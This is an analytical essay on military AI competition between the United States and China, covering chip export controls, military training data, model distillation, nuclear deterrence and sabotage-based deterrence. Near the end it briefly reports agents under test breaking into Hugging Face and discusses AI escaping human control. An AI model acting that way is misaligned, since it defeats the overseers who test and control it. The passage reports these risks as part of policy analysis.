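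Even there, the PLA has first claim on a large national supply. The million people using AI agents in the earlier example would need 40,000 chips, about 2 percent of the two million H100-equivalents China had by the end of 2025. Taking those chips would frustrate the companies that lost them, but it would not stop Chinese AI development. The controls would seriously limit the PLA only if it wanted hundreds of thousands of chips, and no public document shows that it does.

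### The case for tighter controls

People who want tighter controls point to how much computing power China could buy without them. IFP (2026), an American think tank, calculated that the January rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, which would provide about four times the computing power that China could manufacture itself in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations found that a sale of three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. In another study, IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if there were no exports and no smuggling, but less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a less powerful version of its newer chips.

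If these calculations are right, China's computing power should jump when Washington relaxes the rules and stall when it tightens them. The H200 decision would have tested the effect of relaxing them, but Beijing blocked most of the imports. There is some evidence for the effect of tightening them, since Huawei's trouble with memory followed the restrictions on HBM. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could solve that problem. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

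The November rule is a better test because it has already disrupted billions of dollars of cloud business. If supporters are right, the best Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. That would still be weak evidence of harm to the PLA. Researchers would also need to find military units cancelling projects for lack of chips, settling for much older models, or paying so much that they have to give up other purchases.

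### The case against

Some critics say the controls fail because small quantities of chips always leak. The public record fits well with their prediction that the PLA will keep getting the chips it needs for research whatever the rules say. But a data centre that needs 100,000 chips is much harder to hide than 16 chips, and the leaks have not closed China's gap with the United States. Smuggling worth billions of dollars still left China with a small part of the world's computing power.

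Other critics argue that controls speed up China's switch to domestic chips. The newsletter AI Central argues that each reversal in American policy taught Chinese planners that Washington could take chips away at any time. If so, we would expect Chinese companies to buy more Chinese chips, and they have. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chipmakers delivered 1.65 million AI processors in 2025 and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 percent. Huawei's output is on course to nearly double in 2026.

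This doesn't prove that the controls were the cause. China had made chips a national priority by 2015, and in 2026 it discouraged imports even though the United States was offering a faster chip than any it had sold China in over two years. Some claims of success were also premature. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese companies had largely overcome the American curbs, but a year later Huawei could not supply its customers.

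The substitution argument also makes no distinction between two kinds of control that affect Huawei differently. A ban on Nvidia's chips sends Chinese customers to Huawei, which gives it money and experience making chips, while limits on memory and chipmaking machines make it harder for Huawei to fill those orders. A government worried about substitution could therefore sell China finished chips but still refuse to sell it the memory and machines needed to make them, which is roughly what Washington tried with the H200.

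Nvidia preferred a third argument, that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Jensen Huang, who resigned as the company's chief executive in November 2026, had said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Lutnick was blunter in July 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. The argument is that if Chinese programmers keep writing for Nvidia's software, Chinese chips will stay unpopular and Washington will keep the power to cut off supplies.

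Chinese companies seem to want the chips, but according to Tom's Hardware, Beijing told them to stop ordering from Nvidia after Lutnick's remark. It later held back the H200s as well. Many PLA purchase requests also specify Chinese technology. Making China dependent on American chips works only if Beijing allows companies to buy them, and since the middle of 2025 it mostly has not. The chips in Hong Kong would be a useful test of how firm that refusal is. The foreign rental market is closing, which gives Chinese companies more reason to ask for the Hong Kong chips, and Beijing will have to decide how much computing power to give up to protect Huawei.

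## Is military data scarcer than chips?

Good data is harder to get than chips for software that has to recognise an enemy's weapons, but not for AI agents that work through a military's own files. For example, a PLA laboratory can find 16 smuggled chips but can't buy a thousand radar images of an American missile launcher hidden under a net.

### Why civilian data does not fill the gap

A self-driving car company can film more pedestrians by sending out more cars, but an air force can't film a Chinese missile launcher from every angle and in all weather. Many of the public photographs show the launcher clean, in daylight, on parade, while in a drone's images it will appear from above as a few dozen pixels.

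Ordinary photographs are also little use for training software that interprets data from other sensors. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture from echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path, and it works at night and through cloud. In a SAR image, a tank appears as a cluster of bright specks and a shadow, and the specks change with the radar's viewing angle. Researchers still rely heavily on MSTAR, a set of SAR images that American government laboratories produced in 1995 and 1996, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026).

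In the usual MSTAR test, a model learns ten types of vehicle from 3,671 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees. It then has to recognise the same types at 15 degrees. *SAR-GTR* (2025) notes that many models have already reached peak performance on MSTAR, but a good score at 15 degrees is weak evidence of how well a model would perform at 60 degrees.

China's National University of Defense Technology, part of the PLA, built a larger public set. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) says the work took nearly two years and produced 194,324 images, but *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) points out that this counts every picture twice, in two formats, so the real number is about 97,000. All 40 types of vehicle are civilian. The box around the vehicle typically covers only an eighth of the image, so a model could score well by learning the scenery instead of the vehicle.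 To guard against this, one of the set's tests uses different scenes from those in training.

People also have to label the data by drawing a box around each object and naming it. This is harder for military images than for everyday ones, because few people can tell two armoured vehicles apart in a blurred thermal picture. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026), a Ukrainian drone developer who goes by "Walrus" says that good data and labels matter far more than a good model. Merlin Hipp, whose German company trains its AI on "millions" of videos, puts more weight on quantity. Labelling is also expensive. In 2025 the American agency that analyses satellite imagery signed a labelling contract worth $100 million a year for seven years, according to StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2026).

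Military data also goes out of date because the enemy adapts, whereas pedestrians don't try to fool a self-driving car's camera. In 2024 Russian crews began building metal sheds over their tanks to protect them from drones, so a model trained on ordinary tanks would have to learn a new shape.

### A model that was confidently wrong

In 2021, the US Air Force described the failure of an experimental program trained on pictures from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then switched to another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", yet it assigned its answers a 90 percent chance of being right.

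Simpson worried more about the program's confidence than its accuracy. An analyst who receives 100 detections rated at 90 percent expects about 10 mistakes, but this program would have made about 75. A confidence score reflects how well a picture fits the patterns in the training data, and the program's training had not prepared it for images taken from above. Simpson gave round numbers for one experimental program, so the case illustrates how such models fail but doesn't show how often they do.

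Project Maven may have had similar trouble. Its first product analysed video from ScanEagle drones in the Middle East. A week into combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The later Pentagon figure was about 60 percent, and accuracy fell further in bad conditions. The tests probably differed too much for a direct comparison, but one would expect a model to be less accurate with weather and equipment that were rare in its training data.

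### What the United States has

Hegseth's claim that no other military can match America's two decades of operational data is probably true, but much of that data comes from fighting insurgents who had no tanks, warships or air force. *Raven Sentry* describes a model that predicted where attacks would take place in Afghanistan. Its data would do little to help find a Chinese destroyer. Records of helicopter repairs or fuel use depend less on who the enemy was. The 2026 war with Iran must also have added footage of missile launchers and air defences.

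Much of the data also sits in systems that don't work together. In May 2021 Hicks, the deputy defense secretary who later launched Replicator, issued five "data decrees". They told every part of the Pentagon to:

- share data as widely as possible
- list it in a common catalogue
- let other programs read it automatically
- store it in a form that doesn't depend on particular hardware or software
- protect it with modern security

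In January 2026 the Department of War ordered its components to comply with these decrees and deliver their catalogues within 30 days. It also authorised its AI office to release any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose. "Our data advantage is meaningless if our developers and operators cannot exploit it," Hegseth wrote. The decrees were five years old, and Hegseth probably repeated them because some components had not complied.

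There is little public evidence that access has improved since. The catalogues were due on 8 February. Twenty days later, American missiles hit the school in Minab, after an analyst had recorded changes at the site in a system that wasn't connected to the one the planners used. One disaster can't show how the whole department handles data, but the decrees were meant to prevent this kind of failure.

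### What Ukraine has, and who may use it

Ukraine has a large amount of combat footage. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, said in December 2024 that it had gathered two million hours since 2022 (RNZ, 2024).

The defence ministry's platform, Avengers Labs, has 5 million labelled frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. At 30 frames a second, they would make about 46 hours of video. Labellers usually pick frames that are far apart because neighbouring ones are almost identical, but the comparison still shows how little footage becomes training data.

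Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that a system trained on these frames detects 70 percent of enemy targets. Matviyuk, the drone maker, had said that automatic targeting finds fewer than half. The two figures may be compatible, because the ministry can count only targets that somebody eventually found. A tank that stayed hidden from both people and software would not lower the detection rate. The ministry does not give a false alarm rate.

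A cabinet resolution of March 2026 sets the terms for using the ministry's data, according to *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, by the law firm Asters. Ukrainian companies that qualify pay nothing. Applicants can't have links to Russia, and the ministry reviews each proposal within 30 days. Foreign defence authorities can join by agreement, with exceptions that include states under certain EU arms restrictions. Companies train their models inside the ministry's platform and presumably keep them, but nobody may copy or extract the data. The resolution forbids direct access, although *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) describes the platform as giving allies "direct access" to more than two million hours of footage.

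Britain was the first foreign government to join Ukraine's AI training platform for drones. In September 2026 the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects, especially for technology that works without radio links or satellite navigation, according to *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). To protect its soldiers, Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and delays releasing it. The delay makes the data less useful for keeping up with a front that changes every few weeks.

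Another platform, Brave1 Dataroom, offers visual and thermal images of aerial targets in different weather and at different times of day. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. But many developers don't want a huge dataset. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, which lets them retrain quickly and run the models on cheap chips.

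Russia has kept less of its footage from the war in usable form than Ukraine has. Analysts told Euromaidan Press that Russia had no equivalent of Delta, Ukraine's battle-management system. It had also relied on Western servers, so it struggled to save video from all its drones. China could provide storage in return for money or useful data.

### What China lacks

The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. In its deadly 2020 clash with Indian troops, both sides fought with clubs and stones. The Chinese articles that Bresnick studied describe the resulting shortage of combat data.

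The PLA is trying to make up for its shortage of military data by collecting, generating and combining other data. Probasco and colleagues found requests for "deep web crawling" and for tools that use news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension. They also found a request for a system to combine video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. Such data could help an officer follow a foreign crisis, but it is no use for training a missile to tell a warship from a decoy.

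China's shortage of military data may be smaller at sea than on land. American warships regularly sail near China, so Chinese ships, aircraft and satellites can record them from many angles in peacetime. These recordings would be useful in a fight over Taiwan, but they don't show how an American fleet would behave under attack, when it would be jamming radars and launching decoys.

### Substitutes for combat data

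Simulation works best where the physics is well understood. In 2020 an AI program that had trained against other programs beat an experienced American F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, though it always knew exactly where its opponent was, which no real pilot does. By 2023 AI software was flying a modified F-16 against a crewed one in actual flight. Human decisions are harder to simulate, because nobody has equations for how a Chinese admiral, for example, would react to losing two ships.

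Developers can also make synthetic images by placing a computer model of a launcher in thousands of scenes with different light, weather and angles. This might have helped the Air Force's program, which needed pictures from above. The method doesn't help with a launcher whose shape the developers don't know, or with a trick the enemy hasn't tried yet.

Exercises produce real sensor data, but mostly about a military's own equipment and about soldiers pretending to be the enemy. Exercises can also reveal tricks that programmers would not think of, as when Marines hid inside cardboard boxes to evade an AI camera.

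A military can also buy data or collect it from captured equipment. DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, is offering training data from Ukrainian drone video to government and commercial customers. In April 2023, a Russian T-90 tank captured in Ukraine was seen on a trailer at a truck stop in Louisiana. Engineers can record a captured tank with any sensor from any angle, but the recordings won't show changes the enemy later makes to its other tanks.

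Stealing data is cheaper than collecting it, but an army that expects a rival to steal its footage could plant mislabelled images among the real ones. The thief would have trouble finding a few thousand bad labels among millions.

General models may reduce the need for military examples. A model already trained on a very large collection of pictures has learned to pick out edges, shadows and textures, so it needs fewer labelled pictures of tanks than a model that starts from nothing. ATRNet-STAR, a Chinese paper, reports that such a model did better than the others tested. The benefit is probably greatest for ordinary video, which resembles internet pictures, and smaller for radar.

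### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Goldfarb and the political scientist Lindsay argue that as machine learning makes prediction easier, it raises the value of two things it can't supply, good data and clear judgment about which outcomes are worth having. A bank that uses AI to approve loans has a clear goal and millions of past loans to learn from, while a general has few comparable wars to learn from, an enemy trying to mislead him and a government that may not have decided what it wants.

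They therefore expected AI to make people more important in war. In their paper's abstract, which Mind Matters' *Study* (2022) reprints, they also predicted that militaries that adopt AI would tend to become more complex organisations, and that their data and judgment would become attractive targets for rivals.

The general models of 2025 and 2026 weaken part of this argument. A chatbot that summarises reports can be trained on civilian text, without combat footage. Language models also do work that used to require an officer's judgment. Air Force Times reports that Claude, running inside Maven, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. In the Army's exercises, Maven sharply reduced the staff needed for targeting, which counts against the idea that AI makes targeting staffs larger and more complex.

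The war with Iran supports the rest of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument. The outdated record behind the Minab strike was a failure of data, not of prediction. Ranking targets by importance also requires someone to have decided what the campaign is for, and the bombing brought little strategic success. The Pentagon had cut some of the people whose work Goldfarb and Lindsay expect to become more valuable. Air Force Times cites a report that Hegseth reduced the Middle East command's civilian-casualty assessment team from ten people to one.

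### When data is the tighter limit

A rough calculation shows how lopsided a drone recognition model's needs for data and chips are. Suppose a developer trains a small model on all 5 million of Ukraine's labelled frames, going through them 100 times. Processing a frame takes about 29 billion operations, and training on it takes about three times as many, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the weights.

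5 × 10^6 frames × 100 passes × 8.7 × 10^10 operations = 4.4 × 10^19 operations

One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed would finish the training in about 30 hours. If a person needs 30 seconds to label a frame, labelling all the frames would take about 42,000 hours, or a year's work for 21 people. Software can suggest labels and save much of that time, but people still have to check them, and soldiers first have to fly the drones over the enemy. An older chip would add days or weeks to the training, which is little compared with the months or years it takes to collect the footage.

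For AI agents, chips are scarcer than data. An agent that plans deliveries or searches for weaknesses in a network needs access to the right files and systems, but little new labelled data. A million people using agents could need 40,000 chips or more. Incompatible databases can still keep agents from the files they need and leave those chips idle.

The relative scarcity of data and chips also changes when a war begins. A military can stockpile chips in peacetime, but it can't collect footage of tactics the enemy hasn't invented yet. It can prepare to use that footage quickly by training labellers, connecting its databases and building links to send video back from the front. Ukraine had much of this in place by March 2026. Russia had flown drones over the same battlefields for four years but was still trying to build its own version of Delta.

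## Could one state gain a lasting and decisive lead?

A state could plausibly gain a lead in military AI that helps it win a war, but a lead that no rival could ever contest is much less likely. In 1940 Germany had fewer tanks than France but defeated it in six weeks, because German commanders had learned to concentrate their tanks and direct them by radio. By 1943 the Soviet army could do much the same, and Germany was losing the war.

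Trump's June 2026 memorandum promises an advantage that is both "decisive and enduring". For that to follow from having the best AI, four premises have to hold:

- Better AI models produce better armed forces.
- Rivals cannot catch up quickly.
- The lead overcomes a rival's nuclear weapons.
- The rival does not attack before the lead becomes overwhelming.

### From better models to better forces

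In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argued that a state's ability to adopt a military innovation depends on whether it can pay for it and whether its armed forces can reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and reorganisation. Britain completed HMS Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, in 1918. But the Royal Air Force controlled naval aviation for most of the next two decades, and by 1941 the American and Japanese navies had overtaken the Royal Navy in carrier aviation.

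AI software costs little to copy, and civilian customers have already paid for much of its development. Reorganising a military to use it is harder, so by Horowitz's reasoning the country with the best models may not have the best AI-equipped forces. A large and successful military may even do worse than a smaller one, because it has more old habits to give up.

Jeffrey Ding, another American political scientist, makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks general-purpose technologies help the country that spreads them most widely, which may not be the one that invents them. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine tools across more industries. Such technologies also take decades to produce big gains in productivity. Electric motors supplied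 less than 5 percent of the power in American factories in 1900 and about half by 1920, and the big gains came only after owners had redesigned their factories around the motors.

Armed forces might also have to be redesigned. In a RAND study of the American military, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) concluded that it might have to change important parts of how it operates to exploit AI. They examined how AI could affect four military contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. If AI turns out to favour quantity, for example, a navy built around a few expensive ships would gain less from a good model than one with thousands of drones.

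The next forms of AI may spread faster than electricity did. AI agents can write the software that connects a new model to old systems, work that now takes people months. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), expects competition to make slow procurement intolerable. But training drone pilots would still take time, and agents can't build factories by themselves.

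Slow adoption both weakens and strengthens the case for supremacy. It gives rivals time to respond to a better model, but it also makes a well-organised force hard to copy. A rival could steal a model's weights quickly, but its brigades would still lack experience of using the model.

### How AI knowledge leaks

Arbel and Tokson, the law professors who criticise talk of an AI race, argue that an AI leader often helps its competitors advance. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. A product can also show competitors that an approach works, even if its maker discloses little about the methods. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, and said little about how it was made. Arbel and Tokson point out that DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four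 months later.

Distillation copies a model more directly. A developer sends a leading model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones, without needing the leading model's weights. If the answers include reasoning steps, the developer's model can learn those too.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It said they used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges, Just Security reports. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each to pass for an ordinary busy customer. According to Fox News, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the Chinese government directly coordinated the campaigns. The Trump administration later claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3, which Moonshot denied.

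At 1,000 tokens each, sixteen million exchanges come to 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Distillation can therefore improve a model that a company has already trained, but the company still needs thousands of chips to train that model in the first place.

Military researchers use the method too. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. Its researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries for use inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write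 training examples for software that monitors social media.

These cases show that American models help Chinese military research, but not that the PLA has caught up. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the unit published its paper in 2025. Haiku was the smallest model in its family. Some of the other papers use distillation to shrink a model, which doesn't require an American model. The fuller version of the report carried by MyJoyOnline describes one such paper, in which the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrinks an image model so that a drone can keep analysing video after losing its radio link.

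Open models make copying easier still. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, an intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama 2 (Taipei Times, 2024). TechRadar points out that export controls on chips can't restrict the text a model produces. A distilled model usually remains weaker than its teacher, so a state that relied on distillation alone would stay behind, but perhaps by only a few months, which is close enough to contest a lead.

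### Leads that last

Some technologies have spread very slowly, and Arbel and Tokson themselves cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography as counterexamples. The first American stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, entered service in 1983, and China's J-20 stealth fighter followed in 2017. Leads in these technologies depend on factories, huge investment and skills that engineers learn only by doing the work. AI knowledge, by contrast, spreads mostly through papers, online services and researchers who change jobs.

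Military AI depends on both kinds of knowledge. The American lead in chips resembles the lead in stealth aircraft, because a rival can't copy a lithography machine by downloading files, and it is much more secure than the lead in models.

AI that does AI research on its own could make a lead in models last longer. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call fully autonomous AI research "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design better systems that then do the next round of research. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that the early stages are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents have become so important to AI engineering.

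With faster research, any delay would leave a state further behind. If AI let states do ten years of research in one year, a rival four months behind would lack progress that used to take more than three years.

Whether the gap also widened would depend on how much each improvement helped with the next. Let *A* be the ability of a state's AI, and suppose that it grows according to:

dA/dt = A^b

Time is in years. If *b* is below 1, new improvements become relatively harder to find. If *b* is 1, growth is exponential. If *b* is above 1, growth keeps accelerating until something outside the equation, such as a shortage of chips, stops it. The table compares two states on the same path, one six months behind the other, with the follower starting at an ability of 1.

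| Value of *b* | Leader's ability as a multiple of the follower's | The same multiple a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4.00 |

A six-month lead therefore fades, holds steady or grows very quickly, depending on a number that nobody knows. Arbel and Tokson expect returns to diminish, and chips, industry and electricity to set the final limits. They overstate China's advantage in electricity when they write that it added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. It added about a third as much as the American grid has. But they are right that building power stations takes more than better ideas. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments can't base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research.

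A state that had fallen behind in research could still catch up by stealing the weights of the leader's latest model. But Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, warns that China might not stay competitive even with the same models, because it has fewer chips to run them on.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A nuclear-armed state can deter an attack on its homeland if some of its weapons would survive and reach the attacker, which strategists call a secure second strike. The blogger pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that to defeat it, an attacker would need the locations of submarines and mobile launchers, missiles precise enough to destroy them, and a defence against any weapons that survived.

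The attacker would have to be almost perfect. Suppose the target state has 600 warheads, roughly China's number. If each has a 2 percent chance of surviving the first strike, and each survivor has a 10 percent chance of getting past the defences, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one will arrive. To lower that risk to 10 percent, the attacker would have to cut each warhead's chance of arriving from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 5,700. The calculation treats each warhead's fate as independent, but one flaw could affect many warheads at once, disabling them if it is in the target's command system or saving them if it is in the attacker's plan.

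Navies find submarines mainly by listening for them, and AI can help pick out a faint engine from the noise of ships and waves. But one detection isn't enough, because a day later a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 155,000 square kilometres, larger than Greece. An attacker would have to track every missile submarine at sea and then hit them all at the same time. China's six missile submarines are easier targets than the American ones because they are fewer and noisier.

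A truck-mounted missile launcher can drive 30 kilometres in the half hour between two satellite passes. Recognition software could search the whole area in seconds, which human analysts can't do. But the defender can hide launchers in tunnels or under nets and set out inflatable decoys, and the Air Force's experimental program showed that a recognition model can assign high confidence to wrong answers. In 1991 American-led forces hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers from the air for weeks without one confirmed kill. Sensors have improved enormously since then, but a nuclear attacker that missed even a few launchers would risk nuclear retaliation.

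**Command systems.** An AI-assisted cyber attack might block launch orders. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist who wrote a chapter of the Perry World House collection, recommends keeping command systems rigorously separate from other networks. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems already are. Separation can fail, as it did when the Stuxnet program reached Iran's uranium centrifuges. A state can also prepare to launch without a working command system. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system called the Dead Hand. These precautions reduce the value of a cyber attack, though automatic launch increases the risk of a nuclear war by mistake.

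**Missile defence.** Long-range warheads coast through space, where lightweight decoys travel just as fast. Better software could help tell them apart, but the defender would still need enough interceptors. The main American system against long-range missiles has 44, enough to engage 11 warheads at four interceptors each. Fearon doubts that any country could trust a nationwide shield, because nobody can test thousands of parts together under a real attack. A state that feared such a shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country.

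Fearon concludes that advanced AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear destruction. He cites Edward Geist of RAND, who also found in a 2023 book that a successful disarming strike is unlikely, partly because it would require so much information. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* accepts that such a strike is nearly impossible today but argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s.

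They disagree partly about what one may assume. Fearon objects that if people may assume that a future AI has any ability they can imagine, there is no way to choose a sensible policy. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. Both points are fair. The public evidence suggests that nuclear deterrence would survive any AI that engineers can currently describe, but we can infer little from it about an AI far more capable than those engineers.

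The premise matters a great deal to models of an AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares such a race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, *I* the cost of attacking and *D* the damage from retaliation. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning is greater than:

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

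If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, victory has to be worth about 12 to justify a strike with a 90 percent chance of success, and 102 to justify one with a 50 percent chance. Fear of retaliation therefore holds both states back. For the AI race, the model assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely, so there is no retaliation to fear. But if the loser's missiles still work, the loser can retaliate, and winning the race is worth much less.

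### Would a rival wait?

The case for supremacy is partly self-defeating, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack while it still can. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to use force in a crisis.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, turn this motive into a theory of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They expect states to sabotage any rival they see trying to dominate the world through superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state might begin with cyber attacks that spoil a training run, then damage power supplies, and eventually fire missiles at data centres. Under this theory, no state makes an all-out attempt, because each knows that its own project is just as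 vulnerable.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it relies on the threat of sabotaging an AI project before it succeeds, rather than retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat can work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. They want governments to make MAIM more stable by discussing red lines, agreeing on inspections and avoiding drastic steps to shield AI projects from attack.

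Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks the theory into three claims about an American attempt. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent, so on his estimates the theory is unlikely to hold even though each step is more likely than not. The first two estimates alone give a 42 percent chance of serious sabotage, whether or not the United States backs down. All these figures rest on one researcher's judgements.

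Sabotage works only if a state detects the danger in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a new algorithm, as American officials apparently did before DeepSeek released R1. False alarms are also a serious problem. Suppose a rival makes a real attempt at dominance in 5 percent of years, and intelligence agencies detect 90 percent of these attempts but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of other years. Only about a third of their alarms will be real, so a government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack ordinary data centres.

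Governments would also have to decide what justifies an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose intelligence recursion as the red line, but AI can take over research one task at a time, so a state might never visibly cross it. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years. They also argue that a vague threat can deter, because American generals have never said exactly which cyber attack would bring a nuclear response and nobody has tested them. The comparison is limited, because a company letting AI agents do another tenth of its research is much easier to miss than a power grid going dark.

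The main danger of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is escalation. China might strike a data centre to stop a research project, and the United States might see this as an attack on its economy and armed forces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM slows AI safely only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. They add that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation, a point Hendrycks and Khoja make in reply to many of their own critics.

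Sabotage on this scale between nuclear powers has little precedent. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had tested a bomb, but decided against it. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in 2026 only after a war had begun. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower starting a war over apparently harmless research, unless its rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

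In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making sabotage less attractive by building an AI industry that could better withstand disruption. This conflicts with MAIM, which works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. A government that left its laboratories easy to sabotage would also leave them easy for criminals and rival states to steal from.

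### A lead that no state controls

To gain supremacy, a state must also control its own AI. Rendall and colleagues made this the main point of their October 2026 paper, which argues that a country racing to superintelligence could lose the race, provoke a war, or see its AI escape human control. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new because earlier weapons had no goals of their own.

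A race would make loss of control more likely by tempting developers to cut back on safety research. It also encourages secrecy and gives the least careful developer the most influence. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will release it. People who make this argument cite evidence that AI systems already break rules, including METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That was a serious failure of control, but far short of humans permanently losing control, and they accept that permanent loss is not inevitable.

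Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the same danger to argue for racing in 2024, writing that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make its AI safe. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports him, since a team with a larger lead takes more care. But the country has to be willing to slow down once it is ahead, and its rival has to leave it alone while it does. Rendall and colleagues doubt both. They also see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint could prompt it to start.

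They recommend sharing methods for keeping AI under control, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country could share safety methods without giving up its lead.

### What a modest lead needs

Most of these conditions matter only for supremacy. An army has a useful lead if its drones keep working through jamming for six months longer than the enemy's, even if the enemy then copies the software. The army doesn't need to disarm anyone's submarines to gain that lead, and the enemy has little reason to start a nuclear war over it.

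| Premise | For a modest lead | For supremacy |
|---|---|---|
| Better models produce better forces | Needed in one use, such as drones or logistics | Needed across most of the armed forces |
| Rivals cannot catch up quickly | Needed for as long as the war or crisis lasts | Needed indefinitely, or until rivals can no longer compete |
| The lead overcomes nuclear weapons | Not needed | Needed against every nuclear-armed rival |
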